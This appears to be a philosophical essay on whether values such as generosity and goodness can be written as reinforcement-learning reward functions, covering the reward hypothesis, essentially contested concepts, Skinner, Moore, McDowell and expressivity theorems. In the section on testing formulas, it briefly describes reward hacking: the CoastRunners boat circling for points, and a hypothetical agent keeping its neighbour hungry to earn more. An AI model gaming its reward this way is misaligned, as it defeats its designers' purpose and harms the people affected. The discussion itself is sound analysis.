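# Whether goodness, generosity and beauty can be written as reward functions

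## What it would mean to write a value as a reward

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action of an agent. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to make the total of those numbers as large as it can. Researchers have written reward functions for walking robots and board games. Goodness, generosity and beauty are harder to treat this way, because people who speak the same language and look at the same act or object still disagree about whether it is good, generous or beautiful. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising expected total reward. If that is right, the purpose of being generous should have a reward function too.

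### An agent with ten units

An agent has ten units of food, and someone beside it has none. The agent may give some away because it cares what happens to the other person, or give the same amount because neighbours are watching and it wants to be known as kind. It may also keep the ten units and hand over a tin it would never have opened, or give nothing at all.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, describe such a problem with three signals that pass between an agent and its surroundings. The state describes the situation on which the agent's choice may depend. Here it covers how much food the agent has, whether the other person is hungry, whether anyone is watching, and whether the neighbours have already seen the agent give. The action is what the agent does with the food. The reward is a single number that the agent receives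 afterwards. A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the record of past gifts.

Suppose the designer writes a very simple reward, one point for each unit the agent itself eats. Food spoils overnight, so the agent eats whatever it keeps. Suppose also that neighbours who see it give away four units bring it three units on each of the next two days. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and the return is what a policy earns over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

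G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent is farsighted when γ is close to 1 and considers only the next reward when γ is 0.

| Policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Give four units while neighbours watch | 6 | 3 | 3 | 11.13 | 8.25 |

Unlike the impatient agent, which keeps its points, the patient agent gives. To choose well, it needs a value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state. On the morning of day two, an agent that gave in public can expect 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 points, and one that kept everything can expect none. Keeping earns ten points on the first day and giving earns only six, but including the discounted value of day two raises the return from giving to 6 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 11.13, while the return from keeping stays at ten.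 Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* explains that reward is primary and value is a prediction of it.

The patient agent feeds the hungry person even though nothing in this reward refers to that person. On an empty street, where a gift brings no repayment, the same agent would get six points for giving and ten for keeping everything, so it would give nothing.

For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, with no bonus for taking pieces, because designers should use the reward to specify what they want done and let the agent work out how. This advice works because everybody can recognise a win, whereas the ten-unit scene has no outcome that everybody would recognise as success.

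### Why people dispute the word

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) imagined a championship without judges or points. The teams play a game something like skittles, each in its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, and another on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and they try to win over the other supporters. They are all arguing about the same game, but there is no neutral way to settle which team plays it best.

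A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, when its proper use involves endless disputes about what that use is. People use such a concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can specify in advance. Each party knows that others use the word differently and partly understands their criteria. Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. The parties must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps sustain the achievement.

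Gallie's examples of essentially contested concepts are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. Generosity is not on the list, but it meets most of his conditions. Calling someone generous both describes and praises them, so generosity is what philosophers call a thick concept. Its parts are also easy to identify: what the giver gives up, what the gift does for the recipient, why the giver gave, and whether the giver had to.

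People rank those parts very differently. The philosopher Christian Miller, in *True generosity involves more than just giving*, sets three requirements. The giver must part with something they value, so a man who donates CDs he lost interest in years ago does a good thing but not a generous one. The main motive must be concern for the people helped, which excludes a donor who has always given for the publicity. And the gift must go beyond duty, which excludes a professor who meets a student because the job requires it. In the example of the ten units, these requirements disqualify the unwanted tin and the gift for reputation. They may also disqualify the caring gift, if anyone with ten units of food has a duty to feed a hungry person standing beside them.

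Stout (2015), in *Adopting roles*, argues that an act is generous when the giver properly adopts a role whose duties they do not have. On this view, cost, benefit and kind feeling do not make an act generous. In one example, a neighbour, without asking, drives to a school to collect a nine-year-old whose parents are content to let her walk home. The neighbour means well and goes to some trouble, and the child enjoys the ride, but the parent resents it. Stout thinks the parent is right, because the neighbour has taken over a parent's role that was not vacant. Another neighbour happens to drive past the girl in a rainstorm and picks her up, which is generous even though it takes almost no effort. Stout's main ingredient is not among Miller's three, so they disagree about more than how to weight the ingredients.

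Researchers who measure generosity need something they can count. *Virtue Discounting*, a psychology paper on how people see less virtue in an actor who is being observed, defines generosity as "giving an abundance of one's money or time" and doesn't mention motive. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* uses a definition in which one person gives something up to benefit another. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* defines generosity as a willingness to end up relatively worse off so that others are better off, even if the giver doesn't give anything up.

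The laboratories may be neither contradicting each other nor confused. The paper on personality traits warns readers not to confuse its usage with others, which suggests that it is stipulating a meaning, and two stipulations cannot contradict each other. Miller and Stout, however, do contradict each other. Both want to know what generosity is, and both argue from cases they expect any competent speaker to recognise.

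A shared exemplar of generosity is harder to find. The virtue runs through the Western tradition under several names, including hospitality, liberality and charity, as the University of Notre Dame's *What is Generosity?* notes. Scholars disagree even about Aristotle's place in that tradition. Levine, in *generosity as a virtue*, reads Aristotle's pages on liberality as an account of generosity, while Stout finds none in Aristotle. But Gallie met the same difficulty with art, which also has many separate traditions, and still counted it as essentially contested, so generosity qualifies about as well as art does.

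Goodness is a more mixed case. Gallie observed that moral philosophers commonly assume "good" has a central use on which rational people will agree once they share the facts. He granted that saintly characters and acts of self-sacrifice come close to this. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about who was "a good husband". One speaker uses the phrase of a dead man, and another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working but still has reservations. Gallie left readers to draw their own conclusions about moral goodness as a whole. A modest conclusion is that the word has some clear cases and many that people contest.

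Someone can still write a formula for generosity, but it cannot be neutral. Gallie thought a quantitative scoring system for the imaginary championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to work, and a reward function is a quantitative scoring system. Whoever writes one for generosity takes a side in the dispute over what generosity is. Gallie also held that an argument in such a dispute can have real force even for people it fails to convert, so the choice of formula need not be arbitrary, and some choices can be defended better than others.

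### Meaning, behaviour and care

Someone who says that generosity is a reward function may be making any of three claims. The meaning claim is that the word "generous" means the same as some description of rewards. The behaviour claim is that some reward would make an agent behave generously. The care claim is that some reward would make an agent care about others. People often infer one of these claims from another, which is a mistake in each case.

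A reward function could capture what a value means without producing the behaviour. Even if everyone agreed that "generous" meant "scores highly on R", where R measures how the hungry person fares over the next ten years, no sensor could deliver that number in time to teach an agent. An agent may also fail to learn the intended behaviour from a reward it does receive. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. The reward picks out the right event, but every escape earns a total of one, however late, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner.

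The patient agent from the table shows behaviour without care. It hands over four units, and the hungry person eats. Nobody would infer from this that "generous" means "repaid by the neighbours", so the behaviour claim does not need the meaning claim either. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make a similar distinction in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. A person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while a person who makes the same donation to look good does not. Emma Wilkins, writing for the John Templeton Foundation, reports that for Miller a donation made for praise might be a generous act, but acting from generosity requires a mainly altruistic motive. Being a generous person requires acting from generosity consistently, towards friends, strangers and even enemies.

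Care does not guarantee generous behaviour, as Stout's first neighbour shows. She was kind, and she was presumptuous.

The reinforcement learning formalism leaves open whether a reward could produce care. One objection is that it could not, by definition, because the textbook agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. On this view, even if the reward rises with the hungry person's welfare, the agent feeds them to increase its reward, like the donors in Miller's essay who give in order to earn rewards in the afterlife. But the *Introduction* also describes reward as the primary basis for altering the policy, and the resulting agent need not be pursuing the reward that altered its policy. A child whose parents praise it for sharing may come to share for its friend's sake. A policy only pairs states with actions, so two agents with the same policy and the same reward function may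 give for different reasons, and telling them apart takes evidence about how each one works inside.

### Four tests for a formula

A slightly better reward for the ten-unit scene counts both people, giving the agent one point for each unit it keeps plus *w* points for each unit the hungry person receives. Four tests assess how good such a formula is.

A formula passes the test of fit if it gets the clear instances right. With *w* at 1.5, keeping everything scores 10 and giving four units scores 6 + 4 × 1.5 = 12, which is the right order. But the gift from care and the gift for reputation both score 12, so the formula ranks acts without accounting for motives. A formula that scored keeping everything above sharing, with a hungry person looking on, would be wrong. Disputed instances cannot decide the test, because a formula that contradicts Miller's view of the tin only matches the other side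 of a dispute.

Someone also has to set the constants. If *w* is 0.9 the agent keeps all ten units, and if it is 1.1 the agent gives all ten away, but the idea of generosity does not specify which value to use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks the more general question of who has the right to decide which objectives go into a machine when people hold competing conceptions of value. In Gabriel's view, letting the machine infer the number from human behaviour does not avoid this question, because someone still has to choose whose behaviour it learns from.

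The third test, hard maximisation, looks at what an agent does when it pursues the formula with all its ability. At 1.5 it gives away the tenth unit as readily as the first, even though the other person may need only three and the agent is left with nothing to eat. This follows directly from the formula. In other cases the agent engages in reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In Gabriel's example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race. An agent that earns points for food reaching the hungry could similarly earn more by keeping its neighbour hungry.

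The last point is whether the reward transfers to new situations. The agent that gives for repayment fails when the street is empty. The formula with *w* in it still works there because it doesn't refer to onlookers, but it goes wrong outside Stout's school, where it would send the agent to collect a child whose parents want her to walk. The designer could fix this by adding to the state whether somebody else already fills the parent's role. To add it before such a case came up, the designer would already have to know that roles matter, and Gallie's condition that such achievements change unpredictably gives reason to expect more cases like this.

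## The claim that "good" means "rewarded", and its critics

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner held roughly the view that "good" means "rewarded", in which case nobody would need to translate goodness into a reward function. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argued that people should deliberately design the conditions that shape human behaviour, so he had to explain what the designers should aim for. His chapter on values gives this definition: "Good things are positive reinforcers" (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Skinner's Quote of the Day*, 2021). On this view, calling something good or bad means classifying it by its reinforcing effects.

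### Reinforcement as a definition of "good"

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely to happen again. Food reinforces whatever a hungry animal did to get it. Removing a negative reinforcer, such as a hot sun, has the same effect, so someone who escapes the heat by moving into the shade is more likely to do so next time. These definitions don't mention pleasure, and Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, complains that philosophers who wrote about Skinner kept reading it into them. An experimenter can find out whether food reinforces lever-pressing by counting presses, without knowing how the rat feels.

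Skinner's observer infers the reinforcers from changes in behaviour, whereas a designer in reinforcement learning chooses the rewards and the agent's behaviour changes in response. Skinner also recognised conditioned reinforcers, such as money, which reinforce behaviour only because they are associated with something that already does. In reinforcement learning, these are closer to states with a high learned value than to rewards.

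Different things reinforce different people, so "good" on this account always means good for someone or something. Rottschaefer finds three kinds of good in Skinner: a person's own good, the good of others, and the survival of the culture. In the scene with the ten units of food, a gift in front of the neighbours is good for the giver if the neighbours repay it and this makes the giver more likely to give again. It is also good for the hungry person, who eats, and a habit of sharing may help the culture last. On an empty street the giver gets nothing back, but the other two goods remain. Skinner's definition does not specify how much each good should count, so a designer who adopted it would still have to choose a number like *w*, the weight on the other person's food.

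The definition does explain why cultures call different things good. A few basic reinforcers, such as food and sex, are innate, and people learn others as they grow up. People raised with different customs learn different reinforcers, so they call different things good.

The claim that "good" means "rewarded" seems to count too many things as good. The philosopher Gilbert Fulmer raised the case of the Roman emperor Caligula, for whom other people's pain was reinforcing. If good things are positive reinforcers, torture was good for Caligula. One can add that it was bad for the victims, but a critic who thinks torture is simply wrong will want more than an account of whom it was good and bad for.

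Rottschaefer replies that Skinner's science looks for reinforcers that the whole species shares, and that evolution explains why they reinforce. On this reading, Caligula's private tastes have no special standing, and nutritious food is valuable because it keeps an organism working well, whatever it tastes like. "Survival" also covers much more than staying alive, since Skinner's list of what a culture needs to survive includes medical care, a healthy environment, respect for tradition and a willingness to examine its own practices.

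But this reply changes the definition of "good". Nicotine makes smoking more likely and damages the smoker, so cigarettes are good by the laboratory definition but bad by the standard of a well-functioning organism. The second judgment is the sensible one, but it relies on an idea of health, so "good" no longer means "rewarded".

Skinner faced a version of this problem in his discussion of freedom. People resist whips and threats, but they seldom resist wages, entertainment or flattery, and a controller can use these to exploit them. Skinner thought the real danger was a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolts. He could call it bad because it has harmful consequences later, but somebody has to decide how much later consequences count. Suppose a contented labourer gets +2 a day for nine days and −30 on the tenth. Without discounting, the total is −12. With a discount factor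 γ of 0.5, it is about +3.9, because the −30 shrinks to about −0.06. If the system keeps the labourer content until death, the −30 never occurs.

### Approval instead of reinforcement

A more recent theory gives the community the role that Skinner gave the individual. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues ask how people know what conduct fits a situation in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and they also want AI systems to behave appropriately, but much of the theory is about people.

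It starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, including gossip, a nervous laugh or a honk of a car horn. Behaviour counts as normative when a society has a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative, and that convention binds even strangers. Sharing food with a hungry person is a norm in this sense if people generally praise those who share or criticise those who don't.

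Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctioning from reinforcement. A person who has never refused to share can learn from gossip that the neighbours despised someone who did. Their formal condition for being sensitive to disapproval amounts to this:

P(action | situation, memory including disapproval) < P(action | situation, memory without it)

The remembered disapproval may have been directed at someone else. People in this model also don't maximise a reward. They act as if they had asked what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The modeller doesn't have to decide in advance which acts count as approval, because that is a matter of convention too.

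According to Leibo and colleagues, someone who says that X is moral asserts that the community approves of X and disapproves of not doing X. Hearing this makes listeners more likely to do X. The speaker also claims that the norm is very important and applies widely. This account is closely related to the theory that "good" means "rewarded", but not identical to it. It ties moral language to approval, which a designer could easily turn into a reward by giving an agent a point whenever the community approves.

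Norms differ between cultures because they depend on precedent. In one study, Japanese speakers sat farther apart while talking than Venezuelans did, and the Americans' distance fell between the two. Any of these distances would have worked. Once a pattern takes hold, each approval adds to the precedent for the next, and newcomers pick it up. No individual can change a norm alone, although in one experiment a minority of about 25% was enough to switch a whole group to a new convention. Even an arbitrary norm can matter enormously to people. Religious dissenters have accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.

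Approval also has an advantage over simpler formulas because people approve and disapprove of more than outcomes. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana herders in northwest Kenya stories about a failed warrior, who was a coward in some versions and merely unskilled in others. Listeners were more willing to criticise the coward, to refuse him the loan of an animal, or to say he should not marry their daughter. The formula with *w* in it gave the same score to a gift given out of care and one given for show. A community that distinguishes cowardice from incompetence could also distinguish those gifts, at least when it can guess the motive.

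### Moore's open question

The best-known objection to definitions of this kind comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), published long before Skinner's book. Moore considered attempts to define "good" by some natural property, such as being pleasant or being desired. He argued that, whichever property is chosen, a competent speaker can still sensibly wonder whether something that has it is good.

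If "good" meant "rewarded", then "The neighbours reward this gift, but is it good?" would be as pointless a question as "The neighbours reward this gift, but do they reward it?" Anyone who understands the words knows the answer to the second question, but people could argue about the first. Moore concluded from tests like this that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define.

Moore's argument proves less than he thought. A competent speaker in 1700 who had had the chemistry explained to them could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Chemists could discover this only by studying water, not by reflecting on the word. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), treats goodness in a similar way. A natural property could turn out to be what people have been talking about when they call things good, even if "good" and the name of that property have different meanings.

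Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), gives more weight to what speakers already believe. People ordinarily hold many beliefs about what is good, how goodness bears on action, and how it relates to rightness and fairness. For Jackson, goodness is whatever property best fits those beliefs once people have improved them through criticism and argument. Identifying that property takes a lot of work, so someone who understands the word "good" may still doubt a correct analysis of it.

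These replies keep a reduction possible, but its defender now has to support it with actual cases. Chemists could identify water with H₂O because the stuff people already called water turned out to be mostly H₂O, and because its chemistry explained how water behaves. Someone who identifies goodness with reward needs to show a similar fit between the things people confidently call good and the things that get rewarded.

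In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons pressed another objection, based on disagreement between cultures. Suppose "good" refers to whatever a speaker's own community rewards, and two communities reward different things. When one praises revenge and the other condemns it, they are talking about different properties and not disagreeing, like two people who use "bank" for a riverside and a lender. But they seem to be disagreeing, and in Gallie's terms the theory would turn many real contests into confusions. It can explain why moral opinions vary, but not the arguments people have about them.

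### When a society rewards the wrong thing

Leibo and colleagues themselves raise slavery as a test case. Slave societies treated conduct that people now find abhorrent as appropriate, so appropriateness and moral goodness do not always coincide. In a less extreme case, research they cite found that women volunteer for unrewarding work tasks more often than men, are asked to more often, and say yes more often. Everyone involved may feel that this arrangement is appropriate even though it is unfair.

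This concession makes their account of moral language harder to defend. An abolitionist in a slave society might say that slavery is immoral. If that sentence means that the community disapproves of slavery, it is false, and the abolitionist is mistaken about what the neighbours think. But the abolitionist knows that the neighbours approve of slavery, and is criticising them for it.

A defender could answer that the abolitionist is expressing disapproval rather than reporting it, in the hope that it spreads. This is a plausible account of what moral talk does, and it fits the rest of the theory, in which norms change when enough people start to reward and punish differently. But it gives up the claim that "good" means "rewarded". If the abolitionist can be right while nearly everybody else approves of slavery, being good is not the same as having the community's approval.

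The usual repair is to idealize the people who hand out the rewards, as Railton does. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. What is morally right is what people would rationally approve of if they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally. Since the interests of slaves count equally, a society of slaveholders can no longer make slavery right by approving of it.

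That gets the right answer, but mostly because it counts everyone's interests equally, which slaveholders refused to do. Railton offers some independent support by arguing that societies that neglect a group's interests tend to breed discontent, which pushes them towards counting those interests. That pressure would be weakest in the case that worried Skinner, where the slaves are content and nobody revolts.

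One could drop the requirement that everyone be counted equally and ask only that the rewarders be calm and well informed. This avoids building a moral standard into the definition, but it may not remove the bad cases. A calm, well-informed sadist knows exactly how much the victim suffers. More information might change the sadist's mind, but it would not necessarily do so.

Leibo and colleagues reject idealisation for a different reason. They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", defined in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". They object that this treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. In their view, people can disagree fundamentally about core values, and societies hold together through laws, courts and norms for handling conflict. If they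 are right, better-informed rewarders would still give different rewards, and someone would have to choose among them.

Idealised rewarders also send no signals for an agent to learn from. A designer can record what neighbours praise, but has to guess what they would praise if they knew everything and cared about everyone, so the agent learns from the designer's guess.

### Whether generous acts have anything in common

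"Generous" might be easier to define than "good", because it describes the act more specifically. Non-cognitivists hold that value judgements express attitudes and do not report facts. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, they split thick concepts like "generous" into a description and an evaluation, and they think a person could master the description without sharing the evaluation. If they were right, a programmer could write a reward function for the description, which might be something like "gives up a thing of value to benefit another", and leave the evaluation to someone else.

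The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that the split does not work, using kindness as his example. A kind person reliably notices what a situation calls for, and that is their whole reason for acting. If they also need an outside incentive, such as a good reputation, the act does not show kindness.

Suppose a programmer tries to describe kindness as gentleness towards other people's feelings. McDowell points out that sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, and sparing another person's feelings would be wrong. A kind person has to be able to tell when that is so, which takes the sensitivity we call fairness. The same goes for the other virtues, so McDowell concludes that nobody fully possesses one without the rest. In the food example, if four of the ten units belong to an absent third person, handing them over delights the hungry person but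 wrongs the owner. A formula for generosity that ignored ownership would reward this, so the programmer ends up writing rules about property as well.

He also doubts that anyone could complete such rules. However subtle the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to its author, even though the author's views have not changed. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that generalisations about how to act are true only for the most part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Aristotle as a forefather of particularism, the family of views on which ethics does not rest on exact general principles.

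People who find this hard to accept often assume that consistency requires a rule. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that this is the same procedure. The pupil's answers up to 1,000 fit both our rule and whatever the pupil was doing. We are right to be confident that most pupils won't do this, but McDowell thinks our confidence rests on shared human reactions, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and that a rule in the pupil's head would add nothing to it. He argues that if even arithmetic depends on shared reactions, kindness is not defective because it depends on them more obviously.

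His 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" applies this to the proposed split. Think of the things people call generous: a week's wages, an hour spent listening, a forgiven debt, credit for an idea passed to a junior colleague, Stout's lift in the rainstorm. Meanwhile Stout's other lift, from the school gate, looks much the same as the one in the rain and is not generous. Someone with no grasp of why people admire generosity might memorise the list and still be unable to say what belongs on it next. Philosophers call this shapelessness. The acts have no common shape that a person could see without the evaluative outlook. (Frank Sibley had argued in 1959 that no set of non-aesthetic features is enough to make a thing graceful.)

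Shapelessness is a strong commitment. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be broken down must accept shapelessness, along with particularism and a radical holism about reasons. Holism is the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, think shapelessness cannot be right. They start from how descriptive information changes our judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that the promise counts for different amounts as the story grows, but each time we change our verdict, we do so because the described facts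 have changed.

Their argument has two parts. First, a word applies to things because of what those things are like, so if "generous" applies to one act and not to another, the acts must differ in some way that we could in principle describe. Second, people learn the word from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new acts and mostly agree with one another. If generous acts had nothing in common that we could describe, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their agreement would have no explanation.

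Suppose every situation in which someone might give can be described by twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient is hungry, whether anyone is watching, and whether the giver owns the food. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A child has heard verdicts on a thousand of them. If the verdicts follow no pattern, the child can't use those thousand to work out the other 1,047,576. Someone would have to teach the child every one, but children manage with far less teaching than that.

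McDowell had already considered how pupils learn to handle new cases from a few examples and some talk about why each was the thing to do. He finds it hard to believe that they guess a hidden universal formula from so little. He suggests that teaching alters and enriches a sensitivity that pupils have because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers.

This is a good answer to the idea that learners carry a formula around, but a weaker defence of shapelessness, because a sensitivity still has to respond to something. If the child judges two situations differently, something in them, or in what the child knows about them, must have made the difference. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2013) defends shapelessness against the argument from how words apply, and concludes that particularism is still tenable. Still, the learning argument seems hard to answer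 if shapelessness means that there is no pattern at all. Both sides could be right if it means only that the pattern is too intricate to state, and that an outsider who did not care about generosity would never think to look for it.

Many ordinary norms are hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues note that diners in countries where people tip have learned from examples to tell an acceptable tip from an insulting one, but would struggle to state a standard that covers the restaurant, the service and the place.

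A reward function doesn't need a short formula. If the twenty facts include everything that matters, the complete table of 1,048,576 verdicts would itself be a reward function, with a point for every generous act. Nobody could write it out by hand, but a program might learn most of it from examples. Developers attempt roughly this when they train a model on human judgements.

Like Wittgenstein's pupil, a program trained this way can agree with its teachers on every example and then differ from them on the next case. McDowell thinks human pupils rarely do this because they share a nature and a way of life with their teachers, which a program may not. The program's judgments would also depend on who supplied the examples. It would call the lift in the rainstorm generous if it had learned from Stout, but probably not if it had learned from Miller, since the driver gives up almost nothing.

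## Mathematical results on which goals a reward can express

A full table of verdicts on generous acts would be a reward function, but each entry covers one situation, and an agent adds up the entries over time. Computer scientists have worked out which goals such sums can express, and the answer depends on what information the reward function can use as input and how much of a goal it has to reproduce.

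### Who supplies the reward

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted to define intelligence for any machine, so they needed a way to give any machine a goal. They could not rely on language, since explaining a goal to a dog or a cat has little effect. In their framework, the environment sends the agent a reward along with everything else it perceives. For example, an agent might receive 0 when it feels cold, 1 when it feels warm and 0.3 when it feels hot. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what it must do to get reward depends on the environment, which Legg and Hutter leave unspecified.

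Legg and Hutter use rewards as a convenient way to set goals, but Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, makes a broader claim about all goals. Taha reports that Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the idea to morality in a 2023 discussion. On this view, someone may pick up litter partly because other people approve, and moral judgements may differ between societies because the rewards differ. This is close to Leibo and colleagues' account and has the same difficulty explaining the abolitionist, whom hardly anybody rewards.

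In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) consider what happens once an agent has a reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other animals about the hiding places. Silver and colleagues conjecture that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from pursuing some simple reward in a complicated world. The conjecture could be true even if some goals had no reward function.

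Their other example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, which might be assessed by "occasional human inspection", according to a footnote. In the ten-unit scene, the environment contains food, two people and perhaps some neighbours, but no measure of generosity. Somebody has to write a detector that distinguishes a real gift from an unwanted tin, or watch the agent and press a button to reward it. Silver and colleagues welcome human feedback because it can convey fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it", but the agent's goal is then to do whatever pleases the person pressing the button.

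The theorems are about whether any reward could match somebody's preferences about what the agent does, assuming those preferences are already definite.

### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. A history is the whole sequence of what an agent observed and did. One policy is better than another if, from some moment on, it always leads to the preferred gamble. The paper proves that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action, can rank policies in the same order exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Each condition rules out some moral preference that a thoughtful person might hold.

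Completeness requires that, for every pair of histories, a person judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. Someone who finds that justice and mercy cannot be weighed against each other cannot make this judgment when one history is more just and the other more merciful.

Transitivity forbids circular preferences, but a plausible rule for judging generosity can produce them. Suppose a judge ranks three gifts by how much the giver gave up, how much the gift helped and how good the motive was, and calls one gift more generous than another if it ranks higher on two of the three criteria.

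| Gift | Sacrifice | Benefit | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| An afternoon's help | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| A meal | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The coat beats the afternoon on sacrifice and benefit, the afternoon beats the meal on sacrifice and motive, and the meal beats the coat on benefit and motive. These comparisons form a cycle, so no set of numbers can score each gift higher than the one it beats.

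Independence requires that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so when an equal chance of some third outcome is mixed into both. Suppose someone has one tin of food to give to either of two equally hungry people and doesn't mind which of them eats. Many people would still rather toss a coin than simply hand the tin to one of them. Independence rules out this preference, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes can be no better than either. The economist Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind in 1967.

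Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A person violates continuity if they would feed one person rather than two whenever feeding two carried any chance, however small, of killing an innocent person. Few people live by such a preference, though, since most would drive a meal across town despite the small chance of killing a pedestrian.

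The fifth condition is new, and Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. Write *u* for how good a history is, and put the same opening step in front of two histories, A and B. The condition is then

u(step, then A) − u(step, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary with the step. An opening step can shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it. Promises do reverse it. An agent that promised its food to a hungry neighbour ought to hand it over, and an agent that promised to save the same food for a sick child ought to keep it. If nothing in the present situation records the promise, no Markov reward can get both cases right.

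Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people's choices break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair reply about people who miscalculate odds, but it works less well for the coin toss, because people who want to toss a coin would defend that choice after thinking it over.

### Two strangers

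*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task for an agent that learns to maximize reward: listing acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking particular sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

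Being moral often requires the same kind of consistency. Suppose an agent meets two equally hungry strangers, one after the other, and must treat them alike, either giving to both or refusing both. The state records only which stranger is present. Let the reward be *a* for giving to the first stranger and *b* for refusing, and *c* for giving to the second and *d* for refusing. The last column shows the result if the designer gives one point per gift.

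| Policy | Return | One point per gift, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Give to both | a + γc | 1.9 |
| Refuse both | b + γd | 0 |
| Give, then refuse | a + γd | 1 |
| Refuse, then give | b + γc | 0.9 |

The returns of the two equal policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unequal policies. The equal policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unequal ones, because their sum would then be larger. So whatever rewards the designer picks, at least one policy that favours one stranger over the other has at least as high a return as one that treats them alike.

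Rewarding gifts ranks giving to both strangers highest, which may be all the designer wanted, but it also ranks giving to only one above giving to neither. Some people would agree with that ranking because they think feeding one stranger is better than feeding none. Others think the agent owes the strangers equal treatment, whatever it decides to do. A Markov reward in this setting can express only the first of these opinions.

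Tasks that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the environments, some sets had no reward. Sets were less likely to have a reward when their policies differed more from one another, and giving to everyone and refusing everyone differ as much as two policies can. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. A task may also have a reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which makes the test of transfer harder to pass.

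### A state that remembers

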